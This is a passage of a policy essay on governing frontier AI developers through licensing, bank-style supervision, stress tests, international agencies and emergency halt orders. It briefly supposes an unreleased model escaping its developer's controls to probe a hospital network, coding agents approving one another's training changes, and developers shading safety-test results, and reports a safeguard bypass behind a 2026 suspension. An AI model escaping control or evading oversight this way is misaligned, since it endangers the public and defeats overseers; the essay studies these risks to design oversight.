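Licences can protect the companies that already have them. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly between American states, and it admitted no new major carrier. Altman's support for licensing in 2023 therefore made smaller developers suspicious. Anderljung and colleagues recognised the danger and suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply.

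Salvador considers the burden on small firms a shallow problem, because only companies able to spend at least a hundred million dollars on a model would need approval. This argument is persuasive for start-ups far below the threshold, but less so for a company about to cross it, which would be the incumbents' most serious new rival. The airline case suggests a remedy, since the board considered whether the market needed another airline, while the FAA considers whether a plane is safe. A law could forbid an AI agency to consider how an approval would affect competitors, and let it charge fees in proportion to a company's revenue.

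Political favouritism is harder to prevent. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column critical of the Sanders–Casar bill, accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but objects to letting a single cabinet-level agency decide which systems may proceed. The Common Dreams article supports licensing but also warns that an administration could use it to extract unrestricted military access to models. A multi-member commission with fixed terms, like the NRC, offers more protection than a cabinet secretary. But President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025, so fixed terms may not be enough. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would at least make favouritism easier to expose.

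Delay does harm even when the final decision is right. Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, though other economists attributed part of the fall to trends that had begun earlier. Patients who would have benefited from a late or abandoned drug are much harder to identify than those harmed by a bad one, so officials have a reason to be slow. Delaying AI models could hold back medical discoveries and better defences against cyberattacks. It could also mean losing ground to China, which Salvador rates as a deep problem.

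A deadline would help, but it might make decisions worse. Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to develop serious safety problems later, though FDA analysts disputed this result. Salvador proposes that the agency do much of its work while the model is still training. This saves time only if the agency has enough skilled staff to keep up. The FDA's 2024 budget was $7.2 billion, including $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products. An AI regulator would need far less because it would oversee far fewer products, but it would compete for staff with some of the best-paying employers in the world.

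### Open weights and training abroad

A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own machines, so the conditions that *Certified Safe* attaches to an approval would have little effect after an open release. For these models, release is the last moment when a regulator can prevent harm. The AI Risk Evaluation Act explicitly counts open-source release as deployment.

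Supporters of open models could reply that this would end open publication at the frontier, because no developer can prove what strangers will do with its weights. A regulator could instead test the model as an attacker would, with the safeguards removed, and approve publication if it remained harmless enough. Some open models would pass, though the most capable might not. However, an American licence would not stop anyone from downloading an equally capable model published in China, and refusing a licence achieves less as more such models become available.

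A developer might also move its training to a country without a licensing law. It would still need a release licence to serve American customers, just as a foreign drug company needs FDA approval to sell a drug in the United States. As a second source of leverage, Belfield proposes letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. The biggest gap would be internal use of models abroad, because a company could speed up its own research there without selling anything to Americans.

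Sanders and Casar want to use international agreements and export controls to ban superintelligence in other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. This objection is weaker against a licence, because a licensed American company can keep working while the government negotiates.

### Licensing speech and code

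The US Constitution might also limit licensing. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks, which lawyers call prior restraints. Courts have not settled whether training or publishing a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights.

Mark and Scher draw on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project in the 1990s. The government treated encryption software as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish the code. He argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. A district court agreed, and so did a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court in 1999. The full court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. The panel had left open whether object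 code, the version that machines run, is protected, though Mark and Scher read the opinion as denying it protection. Their conclusion about weights is still plausible, because people can't read billions of numbers as an explanation.

Mark and Scher think that a licensing system with proper procedures could survive a First Amendment challenge even if publishing a model is speech. A leading precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proving that a film was unprotected, and allow a prompt ruling by a court. *Certified Safe* instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that the model is safe. That would be acceptable for regulating a machine but legally risky for regulating speech. A pause with no end date, as in the Sanders–Casar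 bill, would be even harder to defend if the *Freedman* rules applied.

A licence's legal risk also depends on what it requires. A rule that a model must not help build biological weapons concerns a dangerous capability, but a requirement to limit misinformation, which *Certified Safe* also contemplates, would have officials judging what a model says about public affairs. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect text that people create with AI, so the misinformation requirement would be the part of a licence most exposed to a lawsuit, and dropping it would make the rest easier to defend.

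Congress would have to create the licence. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authority from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic and political importance, and no existing agency clearly has that authority over frontier AI. Mark and Scher also worry that the usual procedures for writing federal rules are too slow for the technology. A statute could give the agency 60 days to decide and require it to defend any refusal promptly in court, which would help satisfy *Freedman*. But if silence after 60 days meant approval, AI companies would have the advantage drug companies had before 1962.

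## Public supervisors with standing access

A licensing agency loses much of its leverage once it approves an application, but a public supervisor keeps its access. The difference matters most between releases, when a developer may change how it trains a model, start using a new one internally or relax a safeguard without applying for approval.

Suppose a supervisor's staff have accounts on a developer's internal systems and notice that the company's coding agents have started approving one another's changes to the training software. The company plans no release and nothing has gone wrong, so it does not have to file an application or report an incident. The supervisor asks for the approval logs, concludes that too few people are reviewing the changes, and sends the company a confidential finding with 60 days to correct the problem. If the company does nothing, the supervisor takes the finding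 to the company's board, then issues a binding order, and can eventually fine the company or restrict its work.

Bank supervisors work in much the same way. Rosenbacke and colleagues loosely estimate a thousand uses of the lower steps for every use of the highest. The lower steps work only while companies believe that the higher ones will follow.

### Examiners inside banks

American law requires an on-site examination of every insured bank at least once a year, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The largest banks have examiners all year round. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, compared with the six people METR has at Anthropic.

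Examiners read loan files, board minutes and internal audits, and check a sample of loans. They then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements. They also give the bank an overall rating, which it is not allowed to reveal even if the rating is good. A leaked bad rating could start a run, and managers may speak more freely to examiners who keep their findings private. But secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the examiners do their job well.

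A poor rating raises what the bank pays for deposit insurance and can stop it from buying other banks. Examiners also list "matters requiring attention", which management has to correct. If it doesn't, the agency can impose a formal order, fine the bank, remove its managers or limit its growth. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve capped the bank's assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The cap lasted until June 2025. Wells Fargo stayed open, but it lost business with every month of delay. An AI supervisor could similarly limit how much compute a developer puts into its next model until the developer fixes its monitoring.

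There is some evidence that closer supervision makes banks safer. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of the examiners' time, with banks of the same size that are not among the largest in their districts. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans, and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a case in which supervision was reduced. In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, most of its supervisory staff stayed behind, and examinations fell sharply. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks, and more of them failed. The rules had not changed, so the loss of experienced staff seems to have been the cause.

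### The 2009 stress test

By February 2009, investors no longer trusted American banks' reports of their own losses, so the Federal Reserve and other agencies tested the 19 largest banks, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. The agencies wrote two economic scenarios, and every bank had to use both.

| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | More adverse, 2009 | More adverse, 2010 |
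|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| House prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

Each bank estimated its losses on each type of loan and its earnings over the two years. More than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists then compared the estimates across banks and with their own calculations, asked for evidence, and changed figures they found too optimistic. The final step was a subtraction:

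capital gap = capital required at the end of 2010 − (starting capital + earnings and reserves − losses)

The agencies required capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Common equity, the most dependable kind of capital, had to be at least 4% of that total.

In the more adverse scenario, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion. Ten of them would be short of capital, by a total of $185 billion measured from the end of 2008. They had already covered about $110 billion of this through asset sales, share conversions and better earnings than the agencies had assumed. On 7 May the agencies published each bank's share of the remaining $75 billion, including $33.9 billion for Bank of America, and gave the banks six months to cover it. The Treasury promised capital to any bank that could not find it elsewhere. Nine of the ten needed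 no new government money, and the Treasury put more into the tenth, the car lender GMAC.

Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014) found that investors had already worked out which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. The scenario was less severe than it looked, since unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the figure in the more adverse case. The Treasury's promise allowed officials to publish bad results without starting a panic.

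A supervisor can also set a test that is too easy. In July 2010 European authorities tested 91 banks and failed only seven, with a combined capital shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but within months Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) studied an older American stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The regulator had published its model and then left it unchanged for years, and the model assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both companies were still passing in 2008, the year the government took them over.

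A supervisor of AI developers could specify both the task and how much effort developers put into it. For example, it might have every large developer test its best model, without safeguards, on the same simulated company network and with the same computing budget. It could then repeat the test itself on a few randomly chosen models. Judging by the European and mortgage tests, the supervisor should probably write new tasks every year and keep them secret until the test, particularly since a developer could train a model on tasks it had seen.

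Deciding what to require after a failure would be harder. Bank of America knew that it needed $33.9 billion, but if a model broke into the simulated network in 12% of attempts, nobody could say as precisely how much extra protection would make up for it.

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) contrasts the day-to-day supervision of individual banks with the prevention of financial crises. In day-to-day supervision, data are plentiful, the rules are mostly stable and mistakes do little damage. Crises are much harder to prevent because a typical developed country has one only about once every 43 years, and each is different in detail. A public supervisor of AI could likewise become good at checking whether people review the agents' work and still be surprised by the first catastrophe.

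### Letting banks measure their own risk

Under Basel II, an international agreement of 2004, large banks could use their own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The estimate determined the loan's risk weight, and with it how much capital the bank needed:

capital required = loan × risk weight × 8%

A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 100% requires €8 million of capital. If the bank's model lowers the weight to 40%, the requirement falls to €3.2 million, and the bank can use the other €4.8 million to support more lending. The bank therefore gains whenever its model makes a borrower look safer.

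Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) examined loans by German banks, which moved to their own risk models in stages. The same bank therefore had some loans under its own models and others under fixed rules at the same time. The banks' models predicted fewer defaults than later occurred, and the gap was larger at banks with more to gain from a low estimate. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under their own models, which suggests that their loan officers knew the true risk. Plosser and Santos (2018) studied American loans made jointly by several banks and found that banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates for the same loan.

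Changing a risk model can quickly remove a warning, as happened at JPMorgan. In January 2012, one of the bank's trading units was exceeding its risk limit. The bank adopted a new model that cut the unit's measured risk by about half, which put it back under the limit. The unit's trades eventually lost about $6.2 billion, even though the OCC had dozens of examiners on site.

Frontier developers have a similar freedom with their safety tests, and a result below their own danger threshold lets them avoid extra safeguards or a delay. The banking studies don't show that AI companies shade their results, and many safety researchers at these companies probably want to find problems. But shading could go undetected for longer at a developer than at a bank. Borrowers default every year, so researchers could eventually compare the banks' estimates with what happened. They may never be able to make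 that comparison for a developer's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe.

Bank regulators still allowed some use of internal models, but in 2017 they agreed that a bank's risk-weighted assets could not fall below 72.5% of the figure produced by the standard rules, regardless of its own models' results. An AI supervisor could similarly let developers keep designing their own tests, which may be better than any official ones, but require them to run a standard set as well and adopt minimum safeguards if a model did badly on it.

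### The AI bodies that exist

No AI body in Europe or the United States has the combination of access and power that bank supervisors have.

| Body | Legal power over developers | Access | Staff and budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Strong since August 2026: can demand information, evaluate models and require changes; the Commission can fine | By demand, case by case | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work; about €46.5 million of initial funding |
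| UK AI Security Institute | None | By agreement with developers | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None | By agreement with developers | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in 2024 |
| New York's AI office, in the Department of Financial Services | Can receive filings and write reporting rules; the attorney general brings cases | Through developers' filings | Begins its work under the Act in 2027 |

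The European AI Office comes closest to having standing access. When documents don't settle a question, it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and it can ask for access to the source code. The Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the AI Act does not give the office a permanent place inside a developer. The office has to know enough about a problem to ask about it, which is difficult when the problem involves a model the company has never sold. Its 125 staff also work on research, industrial policy and the rest of the Act, which leaves far fewer to examine frontier models.

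The British institute, by contrast, employs many people who can test a frontier model, and developers have repeatedly let it do so before release, but it cannot demand access or order a change. Successive British governments have promised to put its work on a statutory footing but have not passed a law to do so. Companies may share more with people who cannot fine them, but voluntary access is also easiest to withdraw when a test is likely to go badly.

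CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is in a weaker position. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in June 2025 by renaming the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The voluntary process that President Trump ordered in June 2026 would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

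Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November that would make access compulsory. Before releasing or substantially modifying a model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it and information about its training and tests. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by 30, to look for dangerous cyber, biological, chemical and radiological capabilities, and developers would generally have to adopt its recommendations before release. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He may be right about clearances, but the bill would have the government review models at particular points rather than supervise developers continuously, and a model that a company used only internally might never be reviewed.

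New York's office is part of a department that has examined banks and insurers for decades, and it could learn a good deal from that experience. But the amended RAISE Act does not give the office the kind of examination powers the department has over those companies. To see a developer's internal records, the office would need new legislation or an unusually broad reading of its power to write reporting rules.

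### The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary

The FRONTIER Act would give the United States a regulator with some binding powers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill creates in one line of its definitions, would write the rules, register developers, receive audits and incident reports, and license the IVOs that assess the largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce would keep the power to issue emergency orders.

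The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets three deadlines, each 180 days after the law passes:

- minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which the office would then review every year;
- rules for licensing IVOs, including their independence, their finances, how they assess a developer and when they lose a licence;
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is large enough to trigger new duties.

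The minimum requirements could matter most. California and New York let companies set their own thresholds, while a federal official could use minimum requirements to rule out the weakest thresholds. The bill lets the Under Secretary decide how strict the requirements should be.

The timetable is tight. The bill requires the usual federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and responds to the important ones. If the office allowed 60 days for comments, it would have 120 days to find its leader, hire staff, draft three sets of rules, read the comments and finish the rules. The Government Accountability Office (2009) found that the 16 federal rules it examined had taken about four years on average. Statutory deadlines can speed up rulemaking, but agencies often miss them.

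Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year even if the first rules were delayed. If those rules took 18 months instead of six, developers would write their frameworks without the minimum requirements, and the first auditors would check compliance with whatever the companies had chosen.

Funding is another weakness. The section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office includes no section that funds the new office or lets it pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale, and the new office could charge only limited fees. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported, and it also included special hiring powers. If each employee cost $400,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, $100 million would cover 250 people. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, but the authorisation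 would have shown appropriators how much the sponsors thought the job needed. Congress could fund the new office later, though probably not in time for the first 180 days.

The introduced bill does not mention CAISI, so the new office would have no clear claim on the few government employees who already test frontier models. A separate text from the House Science Committee (2026) would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation, also in the Commerce Department but under a different under secretary. If Congress passed both unchanged, Commerce would have one office writing rules for frontier developers and another doing much of the technical work.

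The bill also lacks a step between an IVO recommending a correction and the Secretary acting when a catastrophe is imminent. Until then, the government can do little except seek penalties for breaking the Act. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted independent verifiers and supports the bill, asked for tools to make companies close gaps earlier. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards and would establish an Office of AI Security in the department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). That would make the office much more like a supervisor. A week later, she had still not published the bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

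### Capture and political use

Supervisors who work inside a company for years can come to see its problems as the company does. They depend on its staff for explanations and may hope to work there. American law bars senior bank examiners from taking a job with a bank for a year after examining it, and agencies rotate examiners among banks. Rotation would be harder in AI because there are so few companies to move between.

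How strict supervision is also depends on who does it. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied state-chartered American banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting. Federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. State officials seem to have worried more about the local economy, and some state agencies had fewer resources. A state or country that depends on a few AI companies for tax revenue and jobs could similarly struggle to be strict with them.

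A supervisor may also come to depend on the companies' technology. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that financial authorities compete with industry for the same staff, data and computing power, and may end up using the same AI systems for their analysis. They recommend running alternatives from several suppliers. A supervisor of AI companies would have particular reason to do this if it used a language model to read a developer's logs, since it might otherwise be using the developer's own model to inspect the developer.

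Politicians can misuse a supervisor. The National Rifle Association alleged that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed banks and insurers to stop doing business with the group because of its views on guns. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Supervisors often talk with companies in private, and a hint from someone who controls a company's rating can work as well as an order. An official could hint to an AI company in the same way to influence what its chatbot tells people about an election.

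The Commerce Department also faces questions about the opposite problem, leniency towards a favoured company. Lau and colleagues relay a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. A department spokesman said that officials had followed proper procedure, and nobody has shown otherwise. But the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary appoint the new Under Secretary without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The bill's definition of the post sets no fixed term, so the Secretary could probably also dismiss the Under Secretary at will.

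Involving Congress more closely could make oversight worse. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a National AI Charter Act, which would require AI companies to get a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Inspectors could order emergency shutdowns, and companies worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval, Broadband Breakfast reported. State legislatures once approved American banks one at a time, and politicians traded charters for money and favours. New York ended the practice in 1838 by letting any group that met published conditions open a bank. Legislators are better placed to write the conditions for a charter than to vote on each company.

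Courts provide a different check. A company can challenge a European fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Informal findings are harder to review because they don't formally order anything, and companies seldom want a public dispute with their supervisor. In banking, the main public check comes after a failure. If a collapse costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount, the supervising agency's inspector general must publish a review of the supervision. These reviews are often frank, but an AI supervisor should be reviewed this way without waiting for a disaster.

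A public supervisor could publish annual figures on how many problems it found, how long companies took to fix them and how many fixes are overdue, without revealing secrets. Rosenbacke and colleagues would count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them, which is more informative than counting stops. Legislators could also have an outside team confidentially repeat a sample of examinations.

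A government can weaken a supervisor without changing the law. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. Funding a supervisor through a levy on the companies it oversees, as the OCC does, gives it some protection from annual budget fights, but not from a leader who wants a smaller agency. A well-funded supervisor may still hesitate to act, as the Swiss authority did over Credit Suisse.

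### Supervisors across borders

In June 1974 German authorities closed Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, during the American business day. It had received German marks from other banks but had not yet paid them the dollars it owed. Central bank governors from ten leading economies then set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee now includes central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its decisions have no legal force, so members have to put them into their own law.

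The Basel Committee first agreed that a bank's home authority would supervise the whole group, while host countries would supervise the branches and subsidiaries on their territory. It did not agree on a minimum capital requirement until 1988, when it chose 8% of risk-weighted assets, a standard that more than 100 countries eventually adopted. Since 2012 members have also graded one another's laws. In 2014 they graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second lowest of four grades. The review showed outsiders clearly where the EU's rules fell short, but the committee could not make the EU change them, and the EU did not immediately do so.

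The same division between home and host would suit frontier AI. American authorities can best examine training and internal use at OpenAI or Anthropic, and European ones can examine what those companies sell in Europe. The European AI Office currently has more legal power over these companies than any US federal agency, so the host is doing much of what the home authority would do in banking. If the United States created a supervisor, it and the AI Office could share findings about the same model, provided their secrecy laws allowed it.

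An international network of AI safety institutes has existed since November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run joint tests and compared methods. In December 2025 the network changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Most members have no power over developers, and China does not belong, so the network can help members agree on how to test a model but not on what a company must do about the result.

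Belfield would expand this network in stages into an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Members would start with joint evaluations and then agree on safeguards at AI summits. The agency would later monitor whether countries complied and try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also help countries share in the technology's benefits, to give those without frontier companies a reason to join. Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed an international body that would certify countries rather than companies, so that it would not have to examine each laboratory. Certified countries would refuse to trade in certain AI products from uncertified ones.

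IAEA inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared, and they learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that it had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they already inspected. From 1997 the agency asked countries to accept broader inspections, and many have. An AI agency would face the same problem with undeclared data centres, although it would get some help from the small number of companies that supply the equipment. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive nuclear goods on one international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three.

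He would use that concentration to enforce the rules. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI. This would put strong pressure on countries that import their chips, but much less on the United States, which is home to Nvidia and most of the leading developers, and whose export controls the agreement would rely on.

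## Government orders to halt a model

The United States has already used export controls to cut off users' access to frontier models. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off two models for nearly three weeks after receiving a government directive. Congress did not design export controls for AI, and several proposals would now create a power designed for it.

### What a halt power has to settle

Suppose officials learn that an unreleased model has escaped its developer's controls and is probing a hospital's network. The law's trigger determines whether they may act before anyone is hurt, and its standard of proof determines whether they can rely on a credible report or must first establish what happened. The law also has to assign the decision to a minister, an agency or a judge. The order's scope matters because a ban on releasing the model would not stop the company's staff from running it. If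 the order has an end date, officials must justify extending it, and an appeal gives the company a chance to show that they were wrong.

| | FRONTIER Act, Section 8 | Anthropic's draft bill | Senate negotiators' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of 50+ deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion+ of property damage | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | Model judged unsafe; details unsettled |
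| Source of the danger | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; loss of control | Biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control | Catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear threats |
| Proof | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Not reported | Not reported |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Extent of the government's power unsettled |
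| Duration | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Not reported | Not reported |
| Scope | Training, release and internal use | Release and use; training unclear | Release of certain models |
| Challenge | Hearing at Commerce, then court | Judge rules before the halt | Federal court |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Introduced, not passed | Private draft | No published text found |

### Forty-five days, then ninety

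*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue two kinds of emergency order. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding on current facts.

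The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. If the developer applies on day 10, the ruling may come as late as day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. If it applies on the first day, the ruling is due by day 30 and the provisional order lapses a week after the ruling. A developer that thinks it has a good case therefore has a reason to apply at once.

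At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The same phrase appears in federal contracting rules on suspending contractors, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. This low standard suits an emergency, but the Secretary also appoints the hearing officer. No court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose 45 days, see the order lapse, and never get an ordinary court ruling on whether it was justified.

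After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, but the order normally stays in force during the case. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can bring 10 years in prison.

An order can apply only to certain users, purposes or channels, so the Secretary could block a model's access to the internet and leave its other functions running. The order also covers later versions of the model and, unless the order says otherwise, new models trained largely on its outputs. Without that rule, a company could avoid the order by fine-tuning the suspended model and renaming it.

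The trigger for an order is less clear. Rep. Trahan's office defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, without specifying a probability or number of days. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* complains that the government would learn a lot but could "still only act on large events". For example, a developer would have to report the theft of model weights even if nobody had been hurt, but the Secretary could not respond with even a brief restriction unless a catastrophe was imminent.

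### A judge first

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported on 16 October, would require the Commerce Department to go to a judge before a model could be halted. According to CNA, the draft expressly forbids any other department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The draft's list of dangers is shorter than the FRONTIER Act's, so it might not cover a model that could help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon. The lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

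Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours when the evidence is ready, but preparing that evidence may take longer. Officials would have to explain a technical danger to a judge with no background in it, perhaps using classified material, while the developer's experts argued the other side.

The high trigger also protects the company that wrote it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident the leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. The power could still apply, since the test concerns a risk of such harm rather than harm already done. But a judge who had never seen an AI catastrophe might be hard to persuade that one was imminent.

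### The Senate draft and the kill-switch bill

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. In September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected it to be introduced as early as the following week. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court.

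The duty of care could cover risks that do not meet the FRONTIER Act's emergency trigger. The senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Officials could then question weak safeguards months before a danger became imminent. The usefulness of this power would depend on what happens when the proof is poor, which the September reports did not specify.

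The draft does not appear to have been introduced by 4 December. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own framework, which includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Thune's party then lost its majority in the November election, so Cruz will lose the committee's chair in January. Cruz said after the election that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The draft is therefore unlikely to pass this year.

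Another bill addresses whether a company is technically able to obey a halt order. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the means to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the order as a response to systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents, so it would come after some harm had occurred. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would not cover the unreleased model probing the hospital.

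A shutdown procedure that a company has never practised may not work. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". A regulator could require an annual drill in which the company stops a running model, including any agents it has started on other machines, while an observer times the shutdown.

### The June suspension

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive requiring it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable was on general sale with safeguards, while Mythos had some of them removed and went to fewer customers.

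CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stresses that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

The directive cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It had received only verbal evidence of this. Anthropic said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. This account comes from the company subject to the order, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. According to The News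 International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the restrictions ended on 30 June and customers regained access the next day.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive to Anthropic the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, and notes that a US official confirmed Commerce had issued it. American export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. It is debatable whether this covers a customer who uses a chatbot but never receives the model's weights. Anthropic complied, and no court is known to have ruled on the point. A challenge would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review, though not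 from constitutional claims.

Washington can therefore halt a model without a new law in some cases, and the European Commission can already restrict or recall one. But the American power depended on foreigners having access. A company able to check nationality could have kept serving Americans, and the directive as described didn't stop American staff from using the models or training their successors. Export controls would be a poor tool against a dangerous model that only a company's American researchers used.

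The FRONTIER Act might not have prevented a similar episode. If Anthropic described the flaw accurately, it fell far short of a catastrophe, but a Secretary who thought otherwise could have issued a provisional order. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so they would have ended before the Act's deadline for a ruling from the hearing. Anthropic would still have gained a written statement of the order's basis, and Congress would have received a copy within three days.

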